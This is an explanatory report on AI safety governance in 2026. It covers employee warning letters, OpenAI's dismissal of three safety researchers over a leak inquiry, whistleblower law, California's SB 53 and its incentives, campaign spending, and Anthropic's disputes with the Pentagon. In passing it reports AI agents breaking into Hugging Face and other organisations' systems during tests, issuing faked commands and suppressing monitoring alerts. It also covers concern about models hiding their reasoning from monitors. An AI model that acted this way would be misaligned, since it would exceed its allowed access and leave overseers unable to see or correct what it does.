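In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their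 names.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff at the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging slower development so that safety research could catch up. Many more people signed than in 2024. KJZZ reports over a thousand signatories. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

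The public learned from both letters what some insiders believed, but not what any particular model had done or how carefully anyone had tested it. Those beliefs are useful evidence because they partly reflect things insiders can't disclose. The size of the second letter made signing it safer, since a company can hardly dismiss a tenth of its staff, but that safety makes each signature weaker evidence of strong conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal was. The 90% who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their careers, or not read it.

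In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of the technology wiping out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him days earlier, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Industry leaders Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then both endorsed pacing. It's impossible to separate the effect of the letter from that of the resignation or the break-in.

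### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times has the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. METR's investigators relied on it to learn why the AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to read models' reasoning. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

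Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel and by August had helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the second proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.

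On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

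OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

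The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI has since said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves its complaint about her unclear. In a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed the three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Greenblatt,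 who has since joined METR, denies leaking anything to The Information.

Both sides agree that the three had argued openly for more caution, and OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas. Both sides also agree that the company was investigating a leak when it dismissed them, and that at least some of them had used an unapproved app to talk to an outside researcher. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

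The leak inquiry removed three of the company's most outspoken safety researchers at once, which may look suspicious. But an honest inquiry might well have started with them too, because people who work with outside safety groups are obvious suspects in a leak to one. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter either. Korbak reasonably calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they may also leave the researchers and Greenblatt unable to prove what they wrote, even if they know exactly what it was.

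OpenAI's statement does little to resolve the matter, because a company that had dismissed them for dissent would have written much the same thing. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI could have good legal and ethical reasons to say so little. He also suggests that an earlier case may have influenced this one. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly what he had allegedly done wrong, which Mowshowitz thinks made the company look worse.

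On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to host outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed up METR and three other evaluators, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to break with METR has not come true so far.

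On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also wanted him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the representatives also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They asked for answers by 13 November, but none appears to have become public.

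### What the law protects

Even if the researchers are right about why they lost their jobs, the law may not protect them. Most American whistleblower laws cover people who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal, as the signatories of the 2024 letter complained. For example, running a hacking test without adequate monitoring is reckless but may be legal. An employee who lost her job after reporting such a planned test to the government could have found that no statute covered her.

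Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act has long protected federal civil servants who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law. But the Act doesn't cover employees of private companies, and most states, though not New York, protect those employees only when they report illegal conduct.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically covers warnings from frontier developers' staff. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

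| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security weaknesses; breaches of federal law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
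| Whom they may tell | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Their employer or the federal government | Their employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| Reward | None | None | None |

SB 53 sets a high bar for protecting warnings about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such a law would not have protected an expert tester who thought that GPT-4o's April 2025 update felt slightly off, or someone who foresaw only a break-in at one company. SB 53 also excludes contractors, as well as engineers whose jobs don't include managing such risks, which is most of them. Excluded employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report illegal conduct.

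Within those limits, SB 53 does help employees. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and an outsider has no way to tell who is right. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. They must pass these reports to officers and directors every quarter, so a warning can get past an executive who wants to keep to a release date.

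SB 53 would probably have protected Korbak and Balesni less. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive might count as protected reports if he could show he had reasonable grounds to think that less readable models posed a danger on the scale the law requires. Messages to Greenblatt would not count, because the law does not protect disclosures to outside researchers or journalists.

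The federal bill has no 50-casualty threshold and would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September to fast-track the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November.

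The European directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act widens that coverage by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who sees her company skip this work can report a breach through an anonymous online channel run by the European AI Office. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, many employees of frontier developers work in the United States, where the directive would probably be of little use to someone who lost her job for speaking out.

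### What a warning costs the employee

Suppose an employee has $2 million in company equity and believes there is a 30% chance that she will lose it if she reports a danger. Her expected loss is $600,000. If her warning also lowers the value of the company's shares by 5%, she loses $100,000 even if she keeps them, so her total expected loss is $670,000.

The SEC pays people who report securities fraud up to 30% of the money it collects. SB 53 offers her no reward. If California paid the same share under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, she could earn at most $300,000 from a single violation, which is half of the $600,000, and only if the state won its case. With an even chance of winning, the reward would be worth $150,000 on average, and the fine would have to reach $4 million before her average reward covered the risk to her equity.

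In the earlier example of a developer about to release a model, careful testing spared the public $80 million of expected harm. If the employee's warning had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to such testing, it would be worth $8 million to the public, about thirteen times her expected loss of $600,000. But none of that $8 million goes to her, so if she thinks only of money, she will say nothing.

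Legal protection can help as much as a reward. If it halved her chance of losing the equity, it would save her $300,000, the same as the largest reward. Anonymity also lowers that chance, but only when enough people know the secret, because if only five people saw a test result, the company can investigate all five.

Dismissals, by contrast, raise the risk. If the events of October raised a typical OpenAI employee's estimate of that risk from 10% to 30%, they raised the expected cost of speaking up from $200,000 to $600,000. This would happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, because the remaining staff don't know them. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Clear rules on contact with outside groups, which the three researchers asked for, would at least let staff know which conversations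 could get them fired.

### How far to trust an insider

Employees whose savings depend on their equity also have a motive to believe that their company's safety work is adequate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff took his side. The public will usually hear warnings from a minority of employees, and has to decide how seriously to take them.

Insiders can underestimate or overestimate a risk. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a hacking test, and two weeks later the test's agents broke into Hugging Face. An engineer who sees one alarming result may not know about a safeguard that another team has built. Some employees have grievances, and anyone who has lost a job has a reason to call it retaliation. Rewards would also attract some weak claims.

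These problems are smaller when the employee reports a fact. An official with access to the company's records could quickly check a claim that nobody was monitoring a particular test, whatever the employee's motives. No inspector could confirm Balesni's published view that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans, though it may deserve attention because of what he has seen.

Companies also have secrets they are right to protect. The Free Press Journal reported that, shortly before the October dismissals, the authorities arrested someone for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. If a developer could never dismiss a leaker, its rivals would soon learn its methods along with the public. This is a good reason to send warnings first to an official bound to secrecy, as SB 53 encourages.

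Embedded evaluators could do some of this work, but the developers have limited what evaluators can hear or repeat. Anthropic keeps model architectures off limits to METR, so an Anthropic engineer who thought a new architecture was making models dangerously hard to monitor could not take the details there. She could go to California's attorney general if her job and her concern met the law's conditions, but his office would then need someone who could judge whether she was right.

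## California's SB 53 and the chain from voters to regulators

California voters elect both the state's legislators and its attorney general. In September 2025, the legislators passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report to state agencies. The attorney general can sue developers that violate the law. Each step in this chain of delegation has its own principal-agent problem, because the principal sees only part of what the agent does.

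### Why a large public watches badly

In the earlier example, careful testing was worth $80 million to the public and cost the developer $40 million. The public benefit comes to $2 for each of California's roughly 40 million people. Hardly anyone would spend an evening reading a developer's safety documents for $2, and the effort of anyone who did would mostly benefit other people. The developer keeps the whole $40 million if it skips the tests, so it can profit from hiring lobbyists to fight a testing rule.

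The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group often fail to pursue a shared interest because each does best if the others do the work, whereas a few firms with a lot at stake organise easily. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers because the industry can repay politicians with money and votes. Such regulation can still be strict, since an established company may welcome strict rules that hurt its smaller rivals more.

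Legislators can't watch everything either. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which officials routinely inspect a sample of conduct, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain. They thought legislators were sensible to prefer alarms, because officials on patrol spend most of their time on conduct that nobody minds, while complaints point to what voters care about. The second experiment in Gujarat, where extra random inspections barely improved compliance, fits their view. But people can only complain about a problem if they know about it. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, while the Australian government learned about the Medicare portal from OpenAI's email.

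### From voters to the statute

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But voters choose one candidate for every issue at once, so the candidate learns almost nothing from their votes about which incidents a developer should have to report. Legislators hear about such details mainly from people who follow them professionally.

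State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside safety audits, an emergency shutdown mechanism and clearer liability for harm. Prominent AI researchers supported it, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) recounts that Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose advice became the basis for SB 53. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took a "trust but verify" approach.

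Legislators weakened the new bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and exempted false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. According to Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, legislators had worked with the major companies on their concerns, and Anthropic openly backed the bill in its final stages.

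The exemption for good faith seems fair even though it came from lobbying, because an honest engineer can misjudge a model. Narrowing the incidents that developers must report did more damage, because the public can learn about a danger from an accident that hurts nobody. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

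### What developers have to publish and report

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated. Critics of SB 1047 warned that such a threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficiently trained ones with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's Department of Technology is taking public comments on the definitions.

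Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). They can redact these documents to protect intellectual property. The state holds each company to its own framework, so a company that commits to less has fewer commitments it can violate. By Holmström's test, a framework is informative only if careful and careless developers would write different ones or differ in how well they follow them. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing frameworks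 voluntarily, but argues that a mandate was still necessary because some reported too little or inconsistently.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The incidents that count are:

- death or injury that results from stolen weights or from a loss of control over a model
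- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that applies to employees' warnings
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in probably falls below this threshold. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation want a lower threshold so that the law covers such hacks. The AI agents' faked commands arguably meet the deception clause, but OpenAI would judge that first, and officials might never hear about an incident that a developer decided did not qualify.

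The deadline also runs from discovery, so it never starts for a developer that never reviews its logs. The report goes to California officials, who may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute's reporting rules don't require anyone to warn the victim. A report about the Medicare portal might therefore never have reached Australia, even if it had been filed on time.

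Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This could be the most valuable provision, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model that outsiders could not have tested. But the state gets only a summary of what the developer chose to assess. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

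### What the agencies can see and do

California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the summaries of internal use. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines the incidents and removes the names. Confidentiality is reasonable because details could help hackers, and companies may be franker with an office that won't publish what they send. But customers and voters can't respond to an accident if they don't know which company had it.

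SB 53's first year will end with little evidence to judge the law by and no official count of serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

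SB 53 gives officials no systematic way to check that a developer is following its framework, so enforcement relies on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, as ARI points out. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, oversight under the law depends almost entirely on "fire alarms", where others alert officials to violations, rather than "police patrols", where officials look for violations themselves, and developers control most of the alarms.

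The attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his main case of 2026 under laws older than SB 53. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and court orders that would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major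 developer has found. Whichever side is right about the questions, the attorney general was still asking for facts ten months after SB 53 took effect.

### A $1 million fine against a $40 million saving

In the careful-testing example, a fine deters careless work once the chance of detection multiplied by the fine reaches $40 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even if the state caught every careless developer, one fine would offset only a fortieth of the saving. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the state would have to prove 200 violations each time it caught a developer. The original $10 million maximum would have reduced that to 20.

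SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to publish required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report incidents, or breaking its own safety framework. It doesn't require careful testing, so a company that promised little and tested little could fully comply.

The fine also gives developers almost no reason to disclose an accident. If a developer sees a 5% chance of being found out, a $1 million fine for concealment raises the expected cost of staying silent by only $50,000.

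### Whether publicity makes up the difference

SB 53 can therefore change what developers do only if customers, investors, the press or later legislators act on what they learn. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from restaurants, and it has not held up. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question with better data and found no such effect. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Restaurant grades also had advantages over AI safety frameworks. They were much easier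 to understand, they came from a public inspector, and the diners who read them were the people who might fall ill, whereas many potential victims of an AI model aren't its customers.

In one encouraging case from AI, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the model's system card, the kind of document SB 53 now requires, and reversed the policy within about a day of the criticism. But that safeguard affected paying customers and researchers, who knew what to complain about. Customers seem much less likely to leave over a thin chapter on biological weapons. Investors may care more if an accident could cost the company money, but they have no reason to consider harm the company will never have to pay for.

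Publicity has had its clearest effect on lawmakers. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and ordered recommendations for more, which arrived on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises these recommendations, none of which is law yet. The state would set the baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

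Little of this was due to SB 53, however. The public knew about the break-ins because Hugging Face announced an attack and the developers then published reports that the law probably didn't require. When California legislators questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, the chair, Jacqui Irwin, said the stories had "been in the paper", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

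Candour can also hurt a developer. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal AI agents had managed to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that had investigated less, or published less, would have given him less evidence. A strong duty to report would reduce this disadvantage by making less candid companies disclose their findings too.

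### The case for moving slowly

Many people who take the risks seriously still think California was right to start with disclosure. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had fixed a list of safety tests in 2023 would have missed much of what worries people now, and companies would still be running those tests. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, since acting early can entrench bad policies and acting late can leave people exposed. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, went further, objecting that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" at the expense of demonstrable harms. That objection has looked weaker since July 2026, but entrenching the wrong rules is still a reasonable worry.

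One answer is to write rules about companies instead of models. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed this in 2025, pointing out that American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as businesses because these companies' products change quickly. A regulator could then ask whether a developer investigates its alarms properly, and would not need to predict what the next alarm will be about.

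The argument for patience also depends on evidence arriving. A law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will produce very little evidence until something terrible happens. Other industries collect reports of near misses for this reason. American pilots, for example, can report theirs to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats near misses and whether reports go to a regulator as central design questions. If California wants to go slowly, it should first lower the threshold for reports.

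Lawmakers also need the developers' knowledge. At the August hearing, Anthropic employee Kyla Guru told them that the company had searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. No official could have supplied these figures. But witnesses also choose what to stress. OpenAI's John Lindsay said his central message was that AI can give defenders a meaningful advantage, which may be true but is also what a company selling AI to defenders would want legislators to remember.

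The pool of independent experts is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI. People who may work for a developer next year have some reason not to offend it, though these moves are no sign that anyone wrote something they didn't believe. Newsom's November recommendations show one way to manage this problem. The four outside advisers named with them are academics and former officials, none listed as working for a developer. The state can get facts from the companies and leave standard-setting to advisers like these, provided someone can check the facts.

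### New York, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly, resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline and somewhat higher fines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union has gone much further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the European public may see less than Californians do. According to Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants*, Wiener said the European law relies on private disclosure to government agencies, while SB 53 relies on disclosure to the public.

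| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

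For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine is $600 million. In the careful-testing example, that would be enough to deter careless work even if the Commission caught it only one time in 15. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission has to find people able to judge the work, but its fines are at least about the right size.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no fines. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. Because the accord is voluntary, each company largely decides what counts as compliance. OpenAI, for example, presented its four short agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord. Public promises may still embarrass a company that ignores them,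 but a developer could leave the accord if it found it inconvenient.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Olson's theory predicts that AI companies will outspend the public in politics. In the 2026 midterms they did, but their money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

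Anthropic may sincerely want the rules it pays to promote, but Stigler would point out that it may also find them easier to meet than its rivals do. Andreessen Horowitz similarly warned that SB 53 could entrench the largest companies. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the side of the campaign whose position was closest to public opinion in the polls relied heavily on a developer's money.

The results are hard to interpret. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Wiener, who is going to Congress. The fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores and succeeded, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI law is risky. But the victory also hurt Leading the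 Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million.

By November, voters had turned sharply against AI. Two-thirds told NBC's exit poll that it would do society more harm than good, and Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against big technology companies, won decisively. In another exit poll, cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. That question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. New members of Congress therefore have a mandate to act on AI, but little guidance on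 how developers should test their models.

### States or Washington

The two networks disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws such as SB 53. In July 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt to pass a ban through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In December Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation.

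Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that a few large states are imposing their will on the whole country. This is a real problem of delegation, because a Texan who dislikes SB 53 can't vote against the Californians who wrote it, though it affects the models she uses. Companies also dislike following several sets of rules, and Senator Ted Cruz has called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic".

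But a Texan who wants more protection also gets it from California, and would lose it if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them. Wiener, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), called it "absurd" for the federal government to refuse to regulate AI while telling the states not to. He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. The law already partly allows for a national standard, since Cal OES can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's if it is at least as strict.

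Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A minority can therefore block a national safety law, which suits companies that prefer none. But an ordinary bill to override state laws would also need 60 votes, which helps keep SB 53 in force.

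## Washington's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026

While Congress argued over whether to regulate AI, the Trump administration twice used its existing powers against Anthropic. In February 2026, the Pentagon broke with the company because it would not let the military use its model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. In June, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to switch off both models for everyone. In both disputes, each side claimed to be protecting the public.

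### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

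In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

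On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second. Amodei refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

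On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

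### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit that definition. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

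The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the surrounding words limited the statute to hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for honestly enforcing terms the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the statute might cover even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

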